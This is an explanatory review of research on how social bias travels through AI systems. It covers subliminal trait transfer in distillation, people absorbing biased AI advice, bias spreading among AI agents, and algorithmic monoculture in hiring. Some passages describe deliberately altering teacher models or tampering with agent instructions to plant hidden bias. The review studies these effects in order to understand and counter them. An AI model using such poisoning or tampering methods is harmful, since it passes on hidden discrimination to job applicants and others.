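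Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra parameters. Feng and colleagues' results show that LoRA makes subliminal learning easier but isn't necessary for it. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest possible LoRA did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Penalties that keep a student close to its original parameters strengthened the effect too, though many people would expect them to weaken it. Whether the same data passes on a trait can therefore depend on the training method.

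Feng et al. and Liu et al. both found that transfer was much weaker between different base models. This limits the risk in ordinary distillation, because a large teacher and a small student usually have different base models. Transfer is more likely when a company fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model.

### Whether stereotypes can pass this way

Most of these experiments use simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and Feng and colleagues say it is still unclear which more complex behaviours can pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) came a little closer to social bias. The researchers trained teachers to prefer pictures of certain animals or faces with certain features, then trained students on the numbers these teachers wrote for pictures of geometric shapes. The preference for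 pandas was 40.4%, compared with 30.5% in a comparison student. Preferences for features such as beards and headwear were only 1.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher, and most of those differences could have been due to chance. The faces were computer-generated, and the researchers did not test preferences by race, gender or any other group.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested whether social bias passes from a teacher model to a student model trained on its text. They found that stereotypes can pass through text that never mentions the groups concerned, but only if someone has deliberately altered the teacher. When an unaltered model wrote the data, the student's bias fell or stayed about the same. Maths problems carried almost no bias, even from an altered teacher.

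The results for unaltered teachers are also evidence against the idea that synthetic data always makes models more biased. Proskurina and colleagues got different results, but under different conditions. Cho and colleagues' students had already been through alignment training, were at least 14 times as large, and learned from one set of synthetic data instead of five in a row. Cho and colleagues also used a different test, the ambiguous questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and alignment training often targets the kind of stereotyped answers those questions test for.

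Subliminal learning is therefore possible for social bias, but there is no good evidence yet that it happens by accident. It may also add little bias in ordinary use. A student that shares its teacher's base model already has the stereotypes from pretraining, so subliminal learning matters mainly for traits the teacher acquired later. And most synthetic text mentions people, so a teacher can pass on stereotypes visibly, for example by usually making nurses women and engineers men. Developers can filter out some of that text, but a filter can't catch a bias that no single example shows, so they also need to test the student after training.

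## Do people and AI agents correct a biased output or pass it on?

Organisations that use models for important decisions usually have a person check the output. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 figures in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act also rely on human oversight. But reviewers can correct a bias only if they recognise it and are willing to overrule the model. In the health-care study, doctors could consider information that the score left out, yet they corrected only a small part of the score's bias.

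A model's output sometimes goes to another model. Developers now build systems of AI agents, which are language models that work on a task in different roles and send each other messages. One agent might summarise a job application, a second might score it, and a third might check the score.

### Choosing applicants with biased advice

Wilson and colleagues had people in the US screen applicants online for 16 occupations, and analysed the choices of 528 of them. Half of the jobs were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Other people had rated these four men's work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded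 any trial in which someone chose him, so every remaining choice included two men from one group and one from the other.

Participants first chose without advice. They then made three more choices with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, one set neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderately biased advice, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, then used either that rate or the same rate in favor of the other group.

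The table shows how often the advice favoured the white candidates, and how often people did.

| Advice | Advice, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | Advice, poorly paid jobs | People, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
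| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People had no significant racial preference without advice or with neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they favoured white candidates about as often as the advice did. They slightly resisted severely biased advice but still followed it in most cases.

Even the moderate bias was large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. If people choose two white candidates 75% of the time and one white candidate 25% of the time, they select 87.5% of the white candidates and 62.5% of the others. The impact ratio is then 0.71, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. It was about 1 when the same people chose without advice.

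These figures probably overstate how often a recruiter would follow biased advice. The candidates were about equally good, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse one. People might overrule an AI more often if it recommended someone clearly weaker.

Doubting the AI did not reliably protect people from its bias. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates. Among participants who said the advice was unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by an average of 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people more easily recognise a bias that fits a familiar stereotype. This analysis was exploratory, so its findings need a separate test.

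Some participants took an implicit association test about race and status before screening the applicants, and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. The order of the tasks had a significant effect on how people treated the two types of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The result also combines choices made with every kind of advice and with no advice, so it doesn't show that the test helps people resist a biased AI. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices.

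### How people learn an AI's bias

In the hiring experiment, people could see the AI's advice while they chose. A biased AI may also change the judgements people make on their own. Glickman and Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), using a bias unrelated to social groups. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The right answer was "sad" half of the time, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

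An image classifier trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as "sad". It leaned towards the more common answer, as in the earlier example of nurses, because people's answers were right only 63% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points. After training on random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as "sad".

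They then had 50 new people judge 300 sets of faces. After each judgement, participants saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Over six blocks, they learned to expect sadness. The share of "sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's answer for each set, rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last.

When another group saw answers from people instead, their bias did not grow. Those answers were less biased than the classifier's, and participants were also less swayed by them, changing their minds in 11% of disagreements with a person and 33% of disagreements with the AI. "Sad" responses reached only about 55% in the last block, whether the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's or people's answers as an AI's. Both the AI's stronger bias and people's readiness to believe an AI therefore contributed to the growth in bias.

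Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but their experiment followed the bias through only one cycle, from people to a classifier and back to people. They did not train another classifier on people's more biased answers, so it is unclear how far the bias would have grown.

People can learn good judgement from an AI in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. After 30 rounds with an accurate AI, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a longer version, the error fell by 3.6 points. Participants gave their estimates before they saw the AI's, so they were not simply copying it.

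A biased AI that overstated the percentage by 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, or by 5 points in the longer version, so people adopted at most about a fifth of its bias. They thought the accurate AI had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had equal effects.

The researchers also tested a social bias, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. Of its pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. A hundred people looked at six faces at a time and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share hardly changed. Some participants may have treated the pictures as evidence about real managers, which would be a mistake but not necessarily prejudice.

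### Errors that continue without the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) studied what happens when the AI is taken away. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by deciding whether a picture of tissue contained more dark or more light cells. Some of them saw an AI's recommendations, which were right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for all ten pictures with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

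In an experiment with 199 people, the AI misclassified ten pictures. People who had the AI got 35% of these pictures wrong, compared with 6% for those without it. When both groups then continued without the AI, the people who had used it still got 18% of such pictures wrong, compared with 5% for the others. They were also shown five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified, and gave the answer that matched its earlier mistakes on an average of 2.9 of them, compared with 2.2 for the others.

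In another experiment, practising without the AI first did not help. People who did so got 7% of the critical pictures wrong on their own, but 37% wrong once they had the AI's advice. Those who began with the AI got 37% wrong with its advice and 33% wrong after losing it, a difference that was not significant. About 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

Error rates varied so widely around the averages that some participants probably followed nearly all of the wrong recommendations while others followed almost none. The effect may also fade with time. Participants did the second part of the task straight after the first, and neither this study nor Glickman and Sharot established how long a learned bias lasts.

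### Whether warnings help

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) later used the same task to test warnings. They told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no information about accuracy. While using the AI, the groups got 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical pictures wrong, respectively. When they then worked without it, they got 7%, 13% and 19% wrong.

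People who had heard about the 20% made fewer errors than the uninformed group in the second half of the AI phase, but the differences after the AI was gone were not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. In a third, people who had the warning and the AI still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI.

A warning may have limited effect because people who know the error rate still don't know which recommendations are wrong. The people who got no information estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but still followed many of its mistakes.

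In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning. They asked 48 people without professional expertise to make fictional parole decisions, sometimes with an AI's recommendations and a chart showing how biased the AI might be against an ethnic group. With both, people's decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. But the recommendations were deliberately balanced between groups, and decisions were only marginally fairer with the chart than with the same kind of advice alone. The study is therefore better evidence that fair advice helps people than that a chart helps them resist unfair advice.

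### Stereotypes in a discussion between agents

Discussion might help AI agents correct each other, because a single objection could stop a stereotyped answer. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, using ambiguous questions in the style of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The correct answer to these questions is always "unknown".

Four agents, all running on the same model, answered each question and then discussed it for up to four rounds. In some tests but not others, each agent spoke for a social group, and these groups included the ones in the question. The researchers told the agents to cooperate, debate or compete. The table shows the percentage of the benchmark's own questions on which no agent ended with a stereotyped answer.

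| Setting | GPT-4.1 mini, rival groups | GPT-4.1 mini, no groups | Llama 3.1 8B, rival groups | Llama 3.1 8B, no groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 86.4% | 93.1% | 49.9% | 66.0% |
| Four, cooperating | 84.3% | 93.1% | 40.6% | 59.6% |
| Four, debating | 77.6% | 92.8% | 43.8% | 64.1% |
| Four, competing | 26.7% | 86.5% | 17.7% | 53.2% |

In these tests, agents that discussed their answers in a group never did better than a single agent, and they did much worse when they competed on behalf of rival groups. Much of that decline probably came from the roles, because the competing agents were told to argue for their own group. GPT-4.1 mini did about as well in a group as alone when its agents had no social identity and did not compete.

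Nguyen and colleagues used three measures to track the bias through a discussion. The emergence rate is the share of conversations in which a stereotyped answer appears for the first time in a given round. The propagation rate is the share of agents who switch to a stereotyped answer that has already appeared, out of those who could have switched. The amplification rate is the number of agents with a stereotyped answer divided by the number who had one at the start.

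According to the study's best-known figures, communication caused new bias in up to 70% of cases, spread it to more than 80% of agents and amplified it more than threefold. These are the highest values from any setting, not typical ones. The threefold increase came from Qwen2.5 7B when its agents competed.

A high amplification rate doesn't necessarily mean a high level of bias. If 2% of agents start with a stereotyped answer and 6% end with one, the rate is 3, but if 50% start with one, the rate can't exceed 2. One of the GPT models more than doubled its bias in cooperative discussions, although it was among the least biased overall.

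Bias spread mostly in the first round, and agents rarely corrected it later. It spread less when each agent could see fewer of the others. With five agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, 71% of conversations ended without a stereotyped answer when every agent saw all the others, compared with 84% when they communicated in a chain. Someone can also introduce bias deliberately by tampering with an agent's instructions, and the defences that Nguyen and colleagues tested gave only limited protection.

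### When a chain of agents amplifies or reduces bias

In many systems, agents work in sequence instead of holding a discussion. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, built three systems to predict which school students would fail a course. The simplest had one agent that made the prediction. The next added an agent that explained patterns in the data to the predictor. The last also had a conventional statistical model and a judge. The system used the statistical model's estimate if the predictor agreed with it; otherwise, the judge decided.

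The researchers told some of the agents to favour girls or boys in borderline cases, and measured the effect as

(b_f − r_f) + (r_d − b_d)

where b is a group's predicted failure rate before the instruction, r is the rate after it, f is the favoured group and d is the other group. If predicted failures fall from 30% to 20% among girls and rise from 30% to 35% among boys, the shift is 0.15. The table shows the results for a maths course when the instruction favoured girls.

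| Model | One agent | Explainer and predictor, both biased | System with a judge, only predictor biased | System with a judge, all agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.132 | 0.030 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.053 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.497 | 0.077 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.161 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.143 |

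Adding a second biased agent to the chain increased the shift in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 but reduced it in the other three models. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The paper's main claim, that several biased agents together can shift the results by more than the sum of their separate effects, held for only two of the five models. In the system with a judge, biasing each of Gemini 3's three agents alone caused shifts of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188, while biasing all three together caused a shift of 0.366. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller effect of the same kind. In the other three models, the combined shift was smaller than the sum.

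Arbitration worked well when only the predictor was biased. The average shift was 0.054, 74% lower than the 0.205 in the two-agent system under the same condition. The statistical model had no prompt, so nobody could instruct it to favour a group. But when every agent was biased, there were more disagreements, and a biased judge decided them. The average shift was then 0.157, compared with 0.225 in the two-agent system when both agents were biased.

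The measure counts only the bias that the instructions added. A statistical model trained on biased records would have its own bias, and arbitration would not reduce it.

### A minority that never changes its mind

An agent may also encounter the same biased view repeatedly. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) simulated 50 Llama 3.2 agents discussing government policies for ten rounds. Most agents started with moderate opinions on a scale from −2 to 2, while zero to ten of the 50 always held the most extreme view in favour of the policy. Because the topics were political, the experiment shows how an opinion spreads rather than how prejudice against a group spreads.

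On AI safety regulation, the agents' opinions hardly changed when there was no fixed minority. The other agents' average opinion shifted towards the extreme view by 0.25 with two fixed agents, 1.20 with six and 1.49 with ten. On the other three topics, opinions shifted by 0.66 to 0.78 even without a fixed minority, so the model already tended in that direction.

Berjawi and colleagues compared these results with a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread, in which ten agents with fixed opinions moved the others by only 0.47. But agents in that model gave half of the weight to their original opinion in every round, while the language models had no such rule. If agents only average the latest opinions, a single agent that never changes its opinion will eventually bring all the others to it. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much weight the mathematical model gives to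 original opinions.

The agents' wording became more alike even when their opinions had moved only moderately, so someone who read only their messages would overestimate how much they agreed.

### Why copies of a model are a weak check

Combining several opinions helps when people make different mistakes. A majority vote among repeated attempts by one model reduces occasional errors, but it strengthens a bias that the model shows more than half the time. Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer to a question in 20% of independent attempts. A majority vote among five attempts will be stereotyped only 6% of the time. But if the model gives that answer in 60% of attempts, the vote will be stereotyped 68% of the time, and adding more attempts will bring the figure closer to 100%.

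Using different models only partly solves the problem. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites research on more than 350 language models, which chose the same wrong answer far more often than expected by chance. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) describes theoretical work by Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu in which agents with the same architecture or training data form echo chambers, where the majority view wins even if it is wrong.

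Discussion can make the agents' answers even less independent. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten copies of small models on difficult maths and general knowledge questions. In the worst case, agents adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time. Having each copy check its own work gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than debate. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65% of the failures to agents reinforcing each other's false assumptions. In another 17%, an agent found the right answer but the system did not select it.

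Adding a different model doesn't always help either. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that weaker agents could make a mixed group less accurate, and that debate could do worse than a simple vote. These studies used questions with a correct answer. Copies of a model may be even worse at correcting social bias, because often no calculation or fact would settle the argument.

### What makes a reviewer resist

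People and agents both resisted bias better when they had evidence that did not come from the biased source. The statistical model helped because it made its own prediction from the students' records. But such evidence only helps if reviewers use it, and many of the participants who diagnosed tissue followed the AI even though the cells were in front of them.

Agents that are unbiased when working alone seem to resist others' bias better than unbiased people do. GPT-4.1 mini rarely gave stereotyped answers when working alone, and it remained about as fair in cooperative groups without social identities. People in the hiring experiment also showed no racial preference when deciding alone, but they adopted the AI's preference almost completely. The tasks were very different, so this comparison is tentative. People may also carry a learned bias into later decisions, whereas an agent's change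 of opinion ends with the conversation unless the system saves it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks and simulations. The main exception is *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them a list of recommendations, which they can use or ignore. Across 58,765 jobs, recruiters who searched without the AI's list chose candidates more fairly by gender than the AI did. The fairest results came from recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched for more candidates themselves.

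This is more encouraging than the hiring experiment, but the conditions were different. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters. They look at an average of 106 CVs per job and can add people the AI missed, whereas the participants in the experiment had five CVs and four minutes. The recruiters also chose when to use the AI's list, often based on the type of job, so the type of job may explain part of the difference. Kaya works for Jobindex. The company does not know which candidates employers hired.

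Better AI may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using a better one. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". If this is common, recruiters may catch fewer of the remaining biased recommendations after their company makes its model fairer.

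## Does a shared model shut out the same people everywhere?

When one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, another may still hire them. This is less likely if both employers use the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Later researchers extended the term to similar algorithms, such as models trained on the same data.

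The main worry is systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to rejects them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite the case of Kyle Behm, who kept getting rejected for jobs. He learned that all the employers had used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

A model can make an arbitrary mistake about anyone, so systemic rejection isn't limited to disadvantaged groups. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that systemic rejection is unfair even when the algorithm is accurate overall. If the shared model is also biased against a group, its members can't avoid the bias by applying to another employer.

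### How correlation changes the odds

Suppose each of ten employers rejects 40% of applicants. The share of applicants that all ten reject depends on how often the employers agree.

| How the ten employers decide | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Independently, with the same odds for every applicant | 0.01% |
| Independently, but half of the applicants have a 20% chance of rejection and half have a 60% chance | 0.3% |
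| With the same model and the same information | 40% |

In the second row, the employers share no model but partly agree on who is a strong applicant. That agreement alone makes systemic rejection 29 times as common as in the first row. A rate higher than chance is therefore not enough to show that employers are repeating each other's mistakes.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that divides the observed rate of systemic rejection by the rate that independent decisions would produce. They also tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Models trained on the same data reliably did. Results were mixed for systems built on the same pretrained model, and depended on how the researchers adapted it. Retraining only a final layer consistently led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the whole model. This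 fits what Salman and colleagues found for planted biases.

Better models may still fail the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that deployed systems shared failures in several settings, and that improving the models mostly did not reduce them. Some cases are hard for everyone, but this explained only part of the pattern in a test on skin conditions, where dermatologists' errors partly predicted the models' errors.

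### One vendor and 156 employers

The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that sold screening software based on online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022. They cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could not veto the research.

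Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as planning, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish random people in the pymetrics database from at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. Employers made the final decision, but the average position had 2,404 applications, so they probably never looked at most of the people the model didn't recommend.

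Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That is an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the threshold of 0.8. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and an average over many jobs can hide large differences. Suppose one position's model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. Another position's model recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants. Together, they recommend 55% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, so the combined ratio is 0.91.

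Bommasani and colleagues could test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. In 82 of them, or 10.6%, the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for running many tests. Without that correction, the figure was 17.6%. The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed the test, and these received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people. Only four positions failed it for white applicants.

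If the models for those positions had recommended every group at the highest group's rate, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed. The differences occurred even though the games don't overtly reveal anyone's race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the study probably missed some positions with adverse impact. It also had no independent measure of how well people would have done the jobs. It therefore can't show whether the differences were justified, or whether the employers would have chosen more fairly without pymetrics.

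### How often the models rejected someone every time

Most people in the records (84%) applied for only one position. Of the 35,712 who applied for four, the models rejected 10% from all four. Of the 522 who applied for ten, the models rejected 4%, or about 21 people, from all ten. If every model had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers also made a more careful comparison, using the rejection rates of the positions people applied for, and again found significantly more systemic rejection than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

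Although 42 models served more than one employer, hardly any of these people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most of the correlation came from different models built by the same vendor. One likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly once took the same results to every application in that period.

To find out whether applying more widely would help, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. All 939 people with usable results were recommended by at least some models, and the least successful by 52, or 11%. A person with those odds would still have about a one in three chance that none of ten randomly chosen models recommended them, and a 6% chance with 25 models.

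People don't apply for jobs at random, so the researchers also ran a more realistic simulation. They limited each person to models that had assessed at least one other applicant to the same positions. To bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, people had to apply to 25 models, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing a model's assessment only meant that a recruiter might consider the application, so getting an interview could take many more applications.

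For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked for systemic rejection in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, which had sent fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They treated applications with the same name and other key characteristics as coming from one person, and counted how often no employer contacted that person.

| Number of applications | Fictitious applicants | No contact, if employers decide independently | No contact, observed |
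|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

For every number of applications, the results did not differ significantly from what independent decisions would produce. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised algorithmic screening.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on who was the stronger applicant. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate employers would agree about some of them even if they shared no software, as in the second row of the earlier table. A fairer comparison would follow real people who applied to employers with unrelated screening methods.

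The records also end in 2022, before employers widely used language models to read résumés, and screening people by game results may work differently from screening them by résumé. The study shows that one vendor's models often rejected the same people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

### Different language models, similar decisions

Employers that choose different language models may not get independent opinions, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. In the other, which covered 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for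 random guessing.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Some of this similarity may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and more accurate models are more likely to give them. But employers who all switch to the best available models may also get more similar decisions.

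Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers had each chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have picked the same quarter. Using different models therefore shut out far fewer people than sharing one, but still far more than independent choices would have. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable for the job, so careful human recruiters would have rejected them too.

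*Monocultural Biases* provides the most direct evidence on social bias. Matthew Bone, Fabian Stephany and Maria del Rio-Chanona compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, each from a different provider. They showed the models a job vacancy and two candidates from the same occupation and asked which one to call for an interview. They varied one candidate's name to suggest race and gender, and the graduation date to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. Each model made 121,600 choices.

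The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. This happened to 5.6% of candidates with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. Random choices would have excluded about 1%.

Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. Skills, job titles and degrees explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. Demographic traits explained about 1.5% in both. The models' overall preferences between candidates became much more alike, but their demographic biases only slightly more so. So post-training mainly made the models better at recognising the stronger candidate, which led them to agree on who was weaker.

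Age was the exception to these fairly benign results. Post-training lowered older candidates' chance of a callback by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger candidates'. Their relative chance fell in eight of the ten models, and fell most in IBM's Granite 4, which went from no age difference to a 10-point disadvantage for older candidates. After post-training, all ten models favoured younger candidates, and the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Tests on intermediate versions of one model, Olmo 3, suggested that the bias came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also most improved the model's ability to judge qualifications.

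Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training makes exclusion more unequal, but this depends on the measure of inequality. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with the post-trained ones. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from about 2.9 to 1.8.

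The test also counts candidates as excluded if they lose to the same single rival with all ten models. Someone who lost to a very strong rival might still have beaten most other applicants. The models read short profiles instead of full résumés and, at 14 to 35 billion parameters, were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The age bias is still a concern because it runs in the same direction in all ten models, so an older applicant could not avoid it by applying to employers that use different ones.

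### With a fixed number of jobs, who goes without?

Raghavan, who helped start the debate in 2021, and Hedden argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of systemic rejection. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs and employers fill every job, ten people will not get one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. After one employer hires its first choice, the next employer can hire the second choice that the first employer turned down.

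In one example, three candidates, A, B and C, apply to two firms that hire one person each, and Firm 1 chooses first. If both firms use the same ranking, C goes without a job only when the ranking puts C last. Two of the six possible rankings, ABC and BAC, do that, so if all rankings are equally likely, the chance is one third.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs. C goes without in these cases:

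- Firm 1 puts A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (three rankings), which makes six pairs.
- Firm 1 puts B first (two rankings) and Firm 2 puts A above C (three rankings), which makes another six.

The total is 12 of 36, again one third. The fraction has to be the same because two of the three people always get jobs and random rankings give each person an equal chance.

Real rankings aren't random, so sharing one can change who is left without a job. Suppose A is the strongest candidate, but a program wrongly ranks A last because of a gap in A's work history. If both firms use the program, A gets no job. If Firm 2 ranks the candidates correctly on its own, it hires A, and a weaker candidate is left without a job instead.

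In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model a job market in which each employer estimates every applicant's ability with some random error. They prove that when many employers make independent estimates, almost everyone they hire is among the strongest applicants, because a strong applicant is very likely to impress at least one employer. When employers share an estimate, an error that rates a strong applicant too low excludes that applicant everywhere. The same number of people find work in both cases.

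Firms that share a hiring program can make worse hires overall, even if the program is better than each firm's own recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for two firms. For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any employer, and a recruiter ranks them correctly half of the time and at random otherwise. Two firms with separate recruiters hire people worth 12.71 in total, on average. If both firms instead use a program that ranks the candidates correctly 53% of the time, the average total falls to 12.65, because there is no second recruiter to notice a good candidate whom the first one missed. But each firm does slightly better by using the program, whatever the other firm does, so neither has a reason to stop.

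The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. In a simulated job market by Kim and colleagues, employers made the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They made the best hires when they used the newest models from different companies. Those models agreed with each other more than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy apparently made up for the lost variety.

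Applicants can also gain from monoculture. Someone with a high shared score gets offers from many employers and can choose the one they like best. Peng and Garg predicted this, and it happened in the simulation. Applying to more firms also gave people less of an advantage when all firms used the same model. Someone who applied to 30 firms was then about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The smaller advantage helps people who lack the time or money to make many applications.

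### Whether a shared model excludes particular groups

Peng and Garg state that their results don't cover the risk that monoculture spreads racial or other social biases. Hedden and Raghavan do consider this risk, and they reject the argument that a group is safer with many algorithms because the algorithms are unlikely to all rank its members last. A person can miss out even if no firm ranks them last. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm hires a different first choice.

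Hedden and Raghavan find that the answer depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm places some group at the very bottom, and which group that is varies by algorithm, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude one group, while a mixture may give some people from every group a job. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture could do so by chance. They see no reason to think either case is more realistic.

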